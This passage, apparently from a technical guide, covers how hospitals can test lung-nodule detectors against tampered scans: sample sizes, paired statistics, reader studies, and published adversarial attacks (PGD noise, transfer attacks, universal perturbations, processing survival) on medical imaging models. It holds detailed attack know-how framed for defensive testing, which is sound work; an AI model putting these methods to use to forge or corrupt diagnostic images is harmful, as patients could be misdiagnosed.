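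Example images show that the older generator often failed to draw the nodule or drew it very faintly. A tester using only that generator might have wrongly concluded that the detector could barely detect small synthetic nodules. These generators created whole scans, so the counts may not apply to local edits, but the same failure could occur in any test that skips the radiologist's check.

Scores for general realism cannot replace that check. The researchers also calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how much two collections of images differ, where lower is better. A missing nodule hardly affects this score because nodules fill so little of a chest scan. On scans from Duke University's screening programme, the two generators scored almost the same, at 2.27 and 2.32, but the detector's average sensitivity was 0.63 for the new generator and 0.20 for the old one.

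Testing only large nodules is a less obvious fault, because the overall result can look excellent. In the collection with the 43 small nodules, the detector's average sensitivity over all sizes was 0.68 on the real scans and 0.69 on the new generator's twins. These averages make the twins look equivalent to the real scans, but the detector missed 13 of the 43 small nodules. The tester should set a minimum number of nodules for each size range and report each range separately.

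### Two separate pass marks

Tampering tests answer two questions, and a product can do well on one and badly on the other.

This test compares how often the software marks synthetic nodules and matched real ones. The two rates should be close. If the software marks far fewer synthetic nodules, the generator may be poor, or the software may depend on some detail that the synthetic nodules lack. If it marks far more, the synthetic nodules are probably too obvious. The tester should choose the largest acceptable difference in advance, say 10 percentage points in either direction, and pass the software only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit.

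Ghanian and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on a commercial mammography product. It found 58 of 68 cases with native clusters and 58 of 68 with inserted ones, or 85.3% each. Its sensitivity per image was 72.3% for native clusters and 67.6% for inserted ones, a difference of 4.7 points (95% interval −2.1 to 11.6). This result would pass with a limit of 15 points and fail with a limit of 10, so the tester has to set the limit before seeing the data. A failure at 10 points would mean that the test was too small to rule out a larger difference, and wouldn't prove that the product treats inserted clusters differently.

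The warning question is whether the installed system alerts anyone that a scan may be altered. The system includes everything between the scanner and the radiologist's screen, such as a check of the file's digital signature, a tamper detector or an automatic comparison with an earlier scan. The hospital might require a warning on at least 90% of scans with an injected nodule and at least 90% of scans with a removed nodule, with false warnings on fewer than 1% of originals. Injection and removal need separate pass marks because a combined score could hide a poor result on one of them.

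A warning on a sham is not a false alarm, since somebody has edited the file. The tester can measure the false-alarm rate only on untouched originals, and must not re-save them, because re-saving could invalidate a digital signature.

A perfect nodule detector would mark every real nodule and every well-made synthetic one. The difference between its detection rates for the two would be zero, the best possible result on the first test. If it output only marks, it would fail the second test completely, and better nodule detection would not help. A hospital with reliable file checks could pass the second test even with a mediocre detector. A single "robustness score" that averaged the two test results would therefore be useless to a buyer.

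### How many scans

A perfect result on a small test proves less than it seems to. In the 2019 experiment, the software accepted the fabricated nodules in 30 of 30 patients. The exact method for a 95% confidence interval asks how low the true rate p could be before a run of 30 out of 30 became too unlikely. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end:

p³⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/30) ≈ 0.884

The true acceptance rate for such scans could therefore be as low as about 88%. This calculation accounts only for chance in which patients were tested, not for differences in scanner, generator or product.

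Showing that failures are rare takes far more cases. If a system missed 1% of altered scans, the chance of n cases in a row without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. A hospital that tests 299 altered scans without a miss can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. This bound is one-sided because the hospital only needs to rule out higher rates. The two-sided standard used for the 30 patients would require 368 cases.

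| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The tester has to choose a column in advance. Someone who plans for 299 cases, has one failure and then continues to 473 has had two chances to pass, so the confidence falls below 95%. The same numbers apply to false warnings on originals. Even a test of 299 originals with no false warnings would be consistent with nearly 100 false warnings a year in a programme that scans 10,000 people.

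All these figures assume that the cases are independent, and several nodules in one patient are not. They share a scanner, a dose and often a type of surrounding tissue, so if the software misses one it is more likely to miss the others. A common correction is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of nodules, m is the number per patient, and ρ measures how alike the results within a patient are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same).

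*Validation of lesion simulations in clinical CT data* describes 120 chest scans with six digital lesions each, 720 in total. If ρ is 0.3, these are equivalent to only 288 independent cases, slightly too few for the 1% claim. The lesions also came from a library of 93, so each appears about eight times on average, and a detector that detects one shape poorly will miss it repeatedly.

The simplest solution is to use one synthetic nodule per patient and a different nodule each time. If that is impossible, the tester can score by patient or use a bootstrap. In a bootstrap, a computer repeatedly draws patients at random from the test, keeps all of each patient's nodules together, and recalculates the result. The middle 95% of those results form the interval. If the test has no failures, however, every draw gives the same result. For the 34 injected nodules in the 2019 experiment, the interval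 would run from 100% to 100%, so the exact calculation on 30 patients is better. The four versions of a scan also count as one patient.

### Comparing results in pairs

Because each patient has both a real and a synthetic nodule, the tester can compare them in pairs. This removes much of the variation between patients, such as a noisy scan that makes both nodules hard to find. Pairs in which the software marked both or neither reveal no difference. Only the pairs with different results do:

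difference = (b − c) / n

95% interval ≈ difference ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where n is the number of pairs, b is the number in which the software marked only the real nodule, and c is the number in which it marked only the synthetic one.

If the software detected real nodules and their generated twins equally well, then whenever it found only one of a pair, that one would be equally likely to be the real nodule or the twin. In the *NodMAISI* comparison, the detector found all 43 small real nodules but only 30 of the new generator's twins, so in all 13 pairs with different results, it missed the twin. The probability of all 13 going the same way by chance is 1 in 4,096, so the difference is almost certainly not due to chance, even with only 43 pairs.

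Equal totals can also hide disagreement. In the mammography test, the product missed ten cases of each kind, which could have come from the same ten patients or from 20 different ones.

### Scoring an invented test

Suppose a hospital tests a nodule detector on 100 patients, each with one real nodule and one injected nodule of the same size in the other lung. It has set a limit of 10 percentage points on the difference in sensitivity between real and injected nodules, overall and in each size range.

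| Invented results | 6 to under 10 mm | 10 to 20 mm | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Real nodules marked | 23 | 60 | 83 |
| Synthetic nodules marked | 13 | 70 | 83 |
| Only the real nodule marked (b) | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Only the synthetic nodule marked (c) | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Difference in sensitivity, in points | 33 | −14 | 0 |
| 95% interval, in points | 14 to 53 | −22 to −6 | −9 to 9 |

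The detector passes overall because the interval from −9 to 9 lies within the limit, but it fails in both size ranges. It marked far fewer of the small synthetic nodules than of the small real ones, and more of the large synthetic nodules than of the large real ones. These differences cancel out when the two size ranges are combined.

The next step is to find out whether the generator or the detector is responsible. The radiologist confirmed beforehand that every synthetic nodule was visible, so the generator did not leave the small ones out, though it may have made them too faint. The tester can repeat the test for the small group with copies of real nodules. If the detector marks the copies as often as the patients' own nodules, the generator is more likely the cause. The large synthetic nodules were probably too smooth and distinct, and a better match would include some that are irregular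 or attached to a vessel.

The group of 30 pairs was so small that it had almost no chance of passing. In the whole test, 22% of pairs had different results. At that rate, 30 pairs give an interval of about ±17 points even if the software performs equally well on both kinds of nodule. The group would need at least 85 pairs, and preferably many more.

The sham edits produced marks at two of the 100 empty sites. Editing traces could therefore explain a few of the 83 marks on synthetic nodules, but not most of them. At the real nodules, 82 of the 83 original marks remained after the sham edits. Removing the nodules eliminated 77 of those 82 marks, or 94%.

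The system issued no warnings on the 100 scans with injected nodules or the 100 with nodules removed. By the exact method, the true warning rate for either manipulation is at most 3.6%, so the system clearly fails the second test. It also issued no false warnings on the original scans, but that is true of any system that never warns.

### Published tests of commercial products

Two literature searches in October 2026 found no published test of a cleared commercial lung-nodule product on fabricated nodules. Such a test may exist, because the searches were short and would not have found a manufacturer's unpublished results. The closest match was a mammography study by Ghanian and colleagues, which used a commercial product and inserted findings. However, those findings were copied from real patients, and the study's purpose was to reduce the need to collect new cases when detection software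 is moved to a different X-ray system.

Researchers still test commercial nodule software on genuine scans. *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment* checked products from Siemens Healthineers, Coreline Soft and Optellum against tissue results or at least two years of follow-up scans. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared an FDA-cleared product with radiologists' reports at Massachusetts General Hospital and found frequent disagreement. Either team could have added injected and sham versions of the same scans, because the products were already installed and the genuine scans would have served as the originals.

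## Stress-testing the detector with rare nodules and pixel noise

In the tests described so far, the tester decides in advance how to change a scan, so a weakness that nobody thought of can go unnoticed. Someone with access to the model can instead use an algorithm to search for the inputs on which the detector does worst. The standard algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), can search for pixel noise that changes the detector's output or for a plausible synthetic nodule that the detector misses.

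### How projected gradient descent works

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase it. It repeats this update:

δ ← P(δ + α × sign(∇L))

Here δ is the total change to the image so far. The gradient ∇L measures how fast the loss rises as each voxel gets brighter. The algorithm changes each voxel's brightness by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection P then caps each voxel's total change at a fixed limit ε.

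Imagine a detector that looks at only two voxels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes the raw number o = 30x₁ − 20x₂ − 8 and converts it into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−o)). The image shows a nodule, so the loss rises when the score falls. PGD therefore darkens the first voxel and brightens the second. With a step of 0.015 and a limit of 0.02, the search goes like this:

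| Stage | x₁ | x₂ | o | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.600 | 0.400 | 2.00 | 88.1% |
| After the first step | 0.585 | 0.415 | 1.25 | 77.7% |
| After the second step, before projection | 0.570 | 0.430 | 0.50 | 62.2% |
| After projection | 0.580 | 0.420 | 1.00 | 73.1% |

A real network receives far more voxels (262,144 in the Siemens Healthineers system), so even much smaller changes to each one can add up. If each voxel had a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, shifting every voxel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers o would reduce o by 2.6 and the score from 88.1% to 35%. Random noise of the same strength would raise o at about half the voxels and lower it at the rest, so o would typically change by only 0.005 and the score would stay at 88.1%. A detector that works well despite ordinary scanner noise can therefore still fail on adversarial noise that is no stronger.

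In a real network, unlike in a simple weighted sum, the gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one.

### Searching for a nodule that the detector misses

To find a nodule the detector misses, the algorithm has to change the nodule itself while keeping it one that a patient could have.

To do this, Liu and colleagues first trained a generator that turns a code (a list of numbers) into a nodule. A small change to the code gives a slightly different nodule. They start from a random code, blend the resulting nodule into a patch of healthy lung and run the detector. They then trace the loss back through the detector and the generator to work out how to change the code, and repeat. The projection keeps the code near its starting point, so the generator should still produce a plausible nodule.

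The mean score was 0.82 for 10,000 randomly generated nodules and 0.53 for 10,000 that the search had found, all at least 6 mm across. The nodules from the search were generally smaller and tended to be round and hazy (ground-glass), with or without a solid core. Such nodules are rare in the training data, and commercial products also tend to miss ground-glass findings. The search apparently found a real weakness in the detector without guidance from a radiologist.

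The software's threshold determines how many of these nodules it would miss. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, so if they followed a bell curve, a threshold of 0.40 would keep about four in five of the nodules and a threshold of 0.65 only about one in five.

This kind of test also needs a radiologist to confirm that each image still shows a nodule, because the search can produce images that a detector would be right to ignore. Liu and colleagues report no such check and acknowledge that some of the synthetic nodules were recognisable as fakes. Their generator also couldn't draw spiculated nodules, which have spiky edges and are often cancerous, so the search couldn't find weaknesses in how the detector handles them.

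### The Siemens Healthineers study

Liu and colleagues trained their networks on 6,488 chest scans from LUNA16, the US National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) and the company's own collection, setting aside a tenth of them for tuning. They tested on the set of 174 difficult scans, which had 150 nodules, and on 272 NLST scans with 131 nodules, chosen to match the mix of patients in real screening. They attacked only the detector's second stage, the false-positive reduction network. The work was research and did not test a product on sale.

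After attacking the original network, the researchers fine-tuned copies of it on different extra examples. They trained one copy on the synthetic nodules found by the search, labelled as nodules, another on adversarial noise with the correct labels (adversarial training), and a third on both. For comparison, they trained another copy on Poisson noise, a simple random imitation of the noise in CT.

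| | Original | Synthetic nodules added | Adversarial noise added | Both added | Poisson noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean score** | | | | | |
| Real nodules | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Real nodules with strong uniform noise | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Real nodules with adversarial noise | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Pure random noise | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
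| Pure adversarial noise | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Lung without a nodule | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Lung without a nodule, with adversarial noise | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| **CPM on unaltered scans** | | | | | |
| 174 difficult scans | 88.9% | 91.2% | 90.1% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| 272 NLST scans | 83.6% | 87.9% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 86.3% |

Adversarial noise cut the original network's mean score on real nodules from 0.86 to 0.25. Patches of adversarial noise with no anatomy scored 0.87, slightly higher than unaltered real nodules. The network used a type of output designed to indicate uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, but it still gave these patches high scores.

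The pure-noise result is striking but has little practical importance, because a cube cut from a chest scan never consists only of noise. Adversarial noise had a more worrying effect on lung tissue without a nodule, raising its mean score from 0.14 to 0.82, enough to produce a false mark at most thresholds. These results are all averages, and Liu and colleagues do not report how many nodules crossed the threshold in either direction. A tester should record that share, because the software displays a mark only when an individual score crosses the threshold.

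Training on synthetic nodules fixed the weakness it targeted, raising the mean score for searched-for nodules from 0.53 to 0.88. The training did very little against adversarial noise. Real nodules with adversarial noise still averaged 0.37, and pure adversarial noise scored higher than before. A manufacturer that reports training on hard synthetic nodules has therefore not shown that its detector resists adversarial noise. The mean score for randomly generated nodules also rose, from 0.82 to 0.92, so the retrained network would probably classify fabricated nodules as real more often.

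Retraining raised the CPM of every copy on unaltered scans. Searched-for nodules helped more than random ones, which reached 90.8% and 85.8% on the two test sets. The largest gain was at the strictest setting, 1/8 false positive per scan, where training on searched-for nodules raised sensitivity on the NLST set from 53.7% to 74.4%, or about 27 more of the 131 nodules. At eight false positives per scan, sensitivity fell from 95.7% to 94.8%.

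The CPM gains are uncertain. On the NLST scans, the 95% interval was 74 to 92% for the original network and 81 to 94% for the copy trained on searched-for nodules. Since both networks were tested on the same scans, a paired comparison could have shown whether the improvement was real, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

### Attacking the retrained network afresh

Liu and colleagues calculated the test noise for nodule-free lung patches against the original network, then gave the same noisy patches to the retrained copies. They do not specify which network they attacked for the tests on nodules and pure noise. If it was also the original, the retrained copies were again tested on noise designed for a different network.

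For example, suppose that retraining changes the two-voxel detector's formula to o = 20x₁ + 30x₂ − 22. It still gives the unaltered nodule a score of 88.1%. The old noise, which darkened the first voxel and brightened the second, now raises the score to 90.0%, so a test that reused it would miss the remaining weakness. A fresh search would darken both voxels and lower the score to 73.1%, as low as the old noise brought it before retraining.

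The copy trained on Poisson noise may be an example. It had never trained on adversarial noise, yet its mean score for nodules with that noise was 0.78. Perhaps training on random noise is an easy defence, or perhaps the old adversarial noise didn't work against the new weights. Only a fresh attack on that copy could show which.

Liu and colleagues attacked the copies trained on adversarial noise. Changing the score without leaving visible traces in the image was hard but still possible. This suggests that adversarial training made the network more robust, though they give no figures. Any results that a hospital requests from the manufacturer should come from a new attack on the version being sold, at several noise strengths.

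Fresh noise also matters during training. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) first retrained a network in rounds, each time on adversarial examples calculated in advance against the previous version. They saw no gain in robustness, though they give no figures for this attempt. They then generated new examples throughout training, so that the noise always targeted the current weights, and the network became much more robust. Liu and colleagues calculated all their training noise in advance, which is another reason to test their retrained networks with a fresh attack.

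Balli and colleagues' network helps hospitals choose a radiation dose, rather than detecting nodules. It predicts how confidently a person would see a small cylinder, 3 to 7 mm across, in a plastic phantom, and gives a position and one of four confidence levels, from "not present" to "certainly present". The researchers tested the network on 30,000 images with two methods. One changes every pixel in a single step, and the other searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer.

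The single-step method changed the confidence level in up to 75% of images while the noise was still invisible. This figure includes drops from the highest level to the next one as well as drops to "not present", so it is not the share of cylinders that the network missed. The position was harder to disturb, with success in about 42% of images at moderate noise.

After adversarial training, the single-step method almost never worked at noise strengths up to about 0.01, but it still succeeded in about 60% of images at 0.1. The smallest-change search's success rate fell from 52% to 7%. The network's agreement with human observers on unaltered images did not change significantly. These percentages may not apply to lungs, because a plastic block has no blood vessels or airways that a network could confuse with a nodule.

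An October 2026 search of recent preprints for attacks on nodule detectors returned only this phantom study. The 2020 work from Siemens Healthineers is therefore still the main evidence on a three-dimensional nodule detector, although it is old for this field.

### Cancer classifiers on CT, mammograms and MRI

A malignancy classifier can be just as sensitive. Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, trained three classifiers of the same design to tell cancer from other findings. The CT model used 2,600 lung nodules from LIDC-IDRI, labeled from pathology reports where they existed and otherwise by radiologists' consensus. The mammogram model used 1,696 breast lesions, and the MRI model used 4,000 brain lesions.

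| Accuracy | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| PGD noise of 0.001 | 41.8% | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| PGD noise of 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% |
| PGD noise of 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% |
| PGD noise of 0.002, after adversarial training | 67.7% | 63.4% | 87.2% |

The noise was extremely weak. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as the description of the method suggests, and covers 1,800 HU, a change of 0.002 is 3.6 HU. Ordinary noise in a low-dose screening scan is 20 to 25 HU.

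Accuracy stops falling at roughly the share of images that each model originally got wrong. The MRI model was wrong on 6.4% of unaltered images and right on 6.4% of images with the strongest noise. The noise probably reversed every answer, including the wrong ones, which became right. The remaining accuracy is therefore not evidence of robustness. In a two-class test, the share of answers that change is a better measure of robustness than accuracy.

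Joel and colleagues found medical models far more vulnerable to pixel noise than a model trained on small photographs, which lost only 4 percentage points at a noise strength of 0.002. They suggest this may be because medical images are highly standardised and the networks are larger than the task requires. Image size could also explain much of the difference. The CT images measured 224 by 224 pixels and the photographs 32 by 32, so the CT model received 49 times as many pixels over which tiny changes could add up.

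Adversarial training recovered much of the lost accuracy, raising it by 41 percentage points on CT, 36 on mammograms and 63 on MRI. The paper's text gives higher gains for CT and MRI, but those don't match the accuracies printed beside them. The benefit shrank as the noise got stronger. It is unclear whether the noise was recalculated against the retrained models.

A follow-up, *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023), gives some idea of how adversarial training affects accuracy on unaltered images. It reports accuracies after this training of 75.8% for CT, 66.6% for mammograms and 87.9% for MRI. These seem to be results on an even mix of unaltered and attacked images, because the ordinary models scored about 50%, as they would on such a mix. A model should do at least as well on the unaltered half as on the attacked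 half, so the CT model's accuracy on unaltered images should be at least 75.8%, which is about what it was before retraining. For mammograms, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only 66.6%, so retraining may have made that model worse on unaltered images.

Other results are mixed too. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, from 2021, reports no significant loss of accuracy on chest X-rays when the network used separate internal scaling for real and adversarial images, but worse results when it used the same scaling for both. Whether a detector loses accuracy depends on how the developer does the adversarial training, so a tester should repeat the ordinary performance test after any update that includes it.

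Joel and colleagues also used PGD to find images the model was more likely to get wrong, even without an attacker. They measured how little noise it took to change the model's answer for each image, then removed the most sensitive 20% from the test. On CT, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 81.3%, which implies that the model was right on only about 52% of the removed images, little better than chance. They suggest sending such cases to a radiologist. A manufacturer could build this check into a product, since it needs only the model and the image, not a label.

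### When the forger has no access to the model

A forger who doesn't have a product's weights has to calculate the noise on a similar model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the product.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) tested six three-dimensional networks that outline organs and tumours. They calculated noise on one network, then gave the altered scans to the others to measure how much the noise affected them too. The table shows their results for abdominal CT, with noise calculated on a network called UNet. The Dice score measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the correct one. On unaltered scans, the networks scored 73 to 81 points.

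| Type of change | Dice points lost by UNet | Average lost by the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Single-step noise | 26.2 | 3.4 |
| PGD noise | 43.7 | 1.3 |
| Frequency-based change | 56.2 | 43.4 |

PGD noise severely degraded the performance of the network it targeted but affected the other networks little more than random noise did. The single-step method was weaker but transferred better, probably because PGD's many steps fit the noise too closely to one network. A tester who uses only PGD noise generated on a public model will therefore make almost any product look robust.

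The frequency-based method transferred well. It alters the coarse and fine patterns that make up an image instead of shifting each voxel separately. The calculation may not explain all of its success, because removing information from an image can harm any network. The only random control was pixel noise, and a random change of the same frequency type would have been a fairer control. The frequency method also lost its advantage on head-and-neck tumour scans, the closest of the four datasets to lung nodules.

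All the networks for a given dataset were trained on the same scans, which favours the attacker. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested the effect of shared training data on eye photographs, chest X-rays and tissue slides. Noise made on one model transferred to another considerably less well when the two had been developed on different data, and even less well if their designs also differed. It could transfer much better when both models had been pre-trained on the same everyday photographs, even if their designs differed.

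For lung nodules, the training data shared by a product and a forger's model is most likely to be LIDC-IDRI. A forger can easily build a model similar to a product trained mainly on that collection, but a product trained on a company's private scans is harder to attack. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers avoid relying only on public data and standard components, and that they keep design details private. However, a hospital that knows nothing about the design can't choose a suitable model for its own transfer test.

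An attacker may also need access only once. A universal perturbation is a single noise pattern that works on many images, so someone who obtained one could add it to any scan without further calculation. *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images*, a 2024 survey, describes one that succeeded more than 80% of the time on pneumonia models, and adversarial retraining largely failed to stop it. Nobody seems to have tested a universal perturbation on a nodule detector.

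Bortsova and colleagues argue that adversarial noise is a more likely attack than adding or removing disease, because realistic forgeries are hard to make. The 2019 experiment weakens that argument, at least for lung scans, because CT-GAN's forgeries fooled radiologists as well as the software. A hospital is right to test injection and removal first, since adversarial noise would fool only the software, and probably only if the forger had the model or a closely related one.

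### When the noise has to survive processing

Liu and colleagues fed their altered patches directly to the network. In a hospital, the noise would have to be in the stored scan, which the software would change before passing it to the network.

Rounding voxel values to grey levels may give little protection against noise. Suppose a program uses grey levels about 7 HU wide, as Liao and colleagues' does, and the noise shifts each voxel by 3.6 HU. About half the voxels stay on the same grey level and the other half move by a full level, so the average shift is almost unchanged. With many thousands of voxels, the combined effect on the score could also be almost unchanged.

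Resampling is probably a better filter, because it averages neighbouring voxels. If the noise raises one voxel by 4 HU and lowers the next by 4 HU, their average does not change. Noise that shifts a whole group of voxels in the same direction remains after averaging. The detector's first stage is another obstacle, because a false mark can appear only at a site that this stage proposes as a candidate.

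The neural networks that some hospitals use to clean up low-dose images can also be vulnerable. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (2024) reports that noise designed to spoil one recovery method's output also spoils the output of others to some extent. The paper tested image quality, so it doesn't show that noise aimed at a nodule detector would survive the clean-up.

To check whether the attack survives a particular product's processing, the tester can add the noise to a copy of the stored scan and run the whole installed system on it. A second copy should contain the same noise values shuffled among the voxels, which destroys the pattern but keeps the strength. If only the first copy loses marks, the attack survived processing. If both copies lose the same marks, the product is sensitive to noise in general. Finding no lost marks is weaker evidence, because an attacker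 who knows the processing steps can include them in the search for an effective noise pattern.

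## Testing the radiologist and the software together

A software mark on a fabricated nodule does no harm until a doctor acts on it. The radiologist may dismiss the mark, or may have already accepted the nodule as real, in which case the mark changes nothing. Testing the software alone cannot show whether the mark affected the radiologist's decision. In their 2019 experiment, Mirsky and colleagues tested the radiologists and the software separately, so nobody knows whether seeing the software's marks would have made the radiologists harder or easier to deceive.

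A hospital can find out with a reader study on a prepared set of scans.

### A study with four arms

The study varies whether the scan is authentic or altered and whether the software's marks are shown or hidden. In this invented example, ten radiologists each read 20 scans in each of the four arms, for 200 readings per arm. Each scan contains one nodule, real or fabricated, and the two kinds are similar in size. The software marks every nodule. "Accepted" means that the radiologist reported the nodule and recommended follow-up.

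| Scan | Software marks | Nodules accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic, with a real nodule | Hidden | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Authentic, with a real nodule | Shown | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Altered, with a fabricated nodule | Hidden | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Altered, with a fabricated nodule | Shown | 150 of 200 (75%) |

To see whether a mark makes a radiologist more likely to accept a forgery, the tester compares altered scans with and without marks. Here the marks raised acceptance by 15 percentage points, from 60% to 75%. A tester who had used only altered scans with marks might blame the software for the full 75%.

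In this example, the software's marks raise the share of real nodules that radiologists accept on authentic scans from 80% to 90%, but they also raise the share of fabricated nodules accepted from 60% to 75%. The likelihood ratio, which is the first share divided by the second, falls from 1.33 to 1.20. Radiologists are therefore slightly worse at telling real nodules from fabricated ones when they use the marks, and their acceptance is slightly weaker evidence that a nodule is real.

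The fabricated nodules must not be too convincing. In 2019, radiologists who had not been warned accepted 99% of the injected nodules, so a mark from the software could have raised acceptance by at most one percentage point. The tester can use smaller or fainter nodules, or ask radiologists for a confidence rating and a recommended next step, which can change even when the yes-or-no answer does not.

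When a nodule has been erased from the scan, the same design instead tests whether radiologists search less carefully when they know that the software has found nothing. If the removal is perfect, even a careful search will find nothing, and the two altered arms will have the same results. The test set should therefore include removals that leave a trace, such as a faint remnant of the nodule.

A radiologist who sees both the original and the injected version of a scan may remember it, so each reader should get only one version of each patient's scan, with the versions rotated among the readers. A reader can see the same version twice, with and without the software's marks, if the sessions are several weeks apart and half the readers start with the marks. Some of the authentic scans should be given sham edits. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*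 (2026) describes a small precedent in which two trainee physicians read 128 medical images in random order: 32 with a lesion, 32 with the lesion erased, 32 with a control edit and 32 that never had a lesion.

The tester can also get the radiologist's diagnoses without and with the software in one sitting, by having the radiologist record one before the marks appear and another afterward. Pesapane and colleagues suggest this order as a safeguard in ordinary practice, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. This order suits software sold as a second reader, but not software sold as a concurrent reader.

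Two short searches in October 2026 found no study in which radiologists were shown software's marks on fabricated CT nodules, though a longer search might find one. Some researchers have asked radiologists to recognise altered or synthetic images, and others have measured how radiologists respond when software is wrong about a genuine image.

### Altered mammograms

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest equivalent of the 2019 experiment on another kind of image. The researchers collected 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and trained a classifier to separate cancers from negative cases. They then trained two generative networks, one to insert cancerous-looking tissue into negative mammograms and one to remove it from positive ones.

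| | Cancer removed | Cancer inserted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images in the test set | 74 | 364 | 438 |
| Originals that the classifier got right | 44 (59.5%) | 319 (87.6%) | 363 (82.9%) |
| Of those, answer changed after the alteration | 42 (95.5%) | 209 (65.5%) | 251 (69.1%) |

The overall figure of 69.1% mostly reflects insertion, since 319 of the 363 images were originally negative. Removal succeeded far more often than insertion, the reverse of the 2019 pattern. One likely reason is that this classifier tended to label images negative even without tampering, and missed four in ten of the real cancers.

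The classifier may also have been unusually easy to fool. It had the same structure as the discriminator used to train the generators, so the generators had been trained against a very similar network. The classifier separated fake images by intended diagnosis better than it separated real images by true diagnosis, with an area under the curve of 0.94 versus 0.82.

Five breast-imaging specialists then tried to spot the fakes. They first looked at 100 images that they knew were real, and then judged another 100 without being told that these were real too. Next they judged 436 images, half of them fake. The researchers then showed them 100 real images beside their altered versions, with the differences displayed, and tested them again on 440 new images.

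| Reader's experience | Fakes recognised, before training | Real images accepted, before training | Fakes recognised, after training | Real images accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

Radiologists recognised 29 to 71% of the fakes, but this commonly quoted range doesn't show how differently they behaved. After training, the reader with 13 years' experience recognised 65% of the fakes but also called half of the real images fake. The least experienced reader classified only 46% of the images correctly after training, which is worse than guessing. On average, training raised the share of fakes recognised from 46% to 49% and cut the share of real images accepted as real from 83% to 78%. Zhou and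 colleagues think that education shows promise, but these results give little support for that, at least for training this brief.

They also suggest that the extra false alarms would be an acceptably small burden on a clinic. Suppose that one mammogram in 1,000 has been altered and that the reader is as good as the best of the five, who recognised 71% of fakes and called 6% of real images fake. Out of 100,000 mammograms, this reader would catch 71 of the 100 altered ones and raise about 6,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 85 would be correct.

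Even that is optimistic, because a hospital's images are nearly all genuine, and its radiologists would rarely have fakes to compare them with. When all the images were real, the same reader called 40% of them fake, and this rate fell to 6% only when there were fakes for comparison. The reader had reason to suspect a trick, though, and radiologists would be far less suspicious on an ordinary working day.

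Zhou and colleagues did not ask the readers for a diagnosis or show them the classifier's output. A radiologist who fails to recognise a fake may still dismiss the inserted tissue as harmless, so the share of unrecognised fakes doesn't measure how many women the readers would have misdiagnosed.

### Whole synthetic X-rays

The X-ray study that RSNA announced in March 2026 is *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, by Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues, published in *Radiology*. Its design is a good model for a tampering test because the 17 radiologists began without knowing its purpose. They assessed the quality of 154 X-rays, half of them generated by ChatGPT using OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and gave diagnoses. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. After learning the study's purpose, the radiologists sorted the images into real and synthetic. They did the same with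 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, an image generator built at Stanford for chest X-rays.

| | ChatGPT set (154 images) | RoentGen set (110 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' mean accuracy once warned | 75% (95% interval 68 to 81) | 70% (95% interval 62 to 78) |
| Four multimodal models | 56 to 85% | 52 to 89% |

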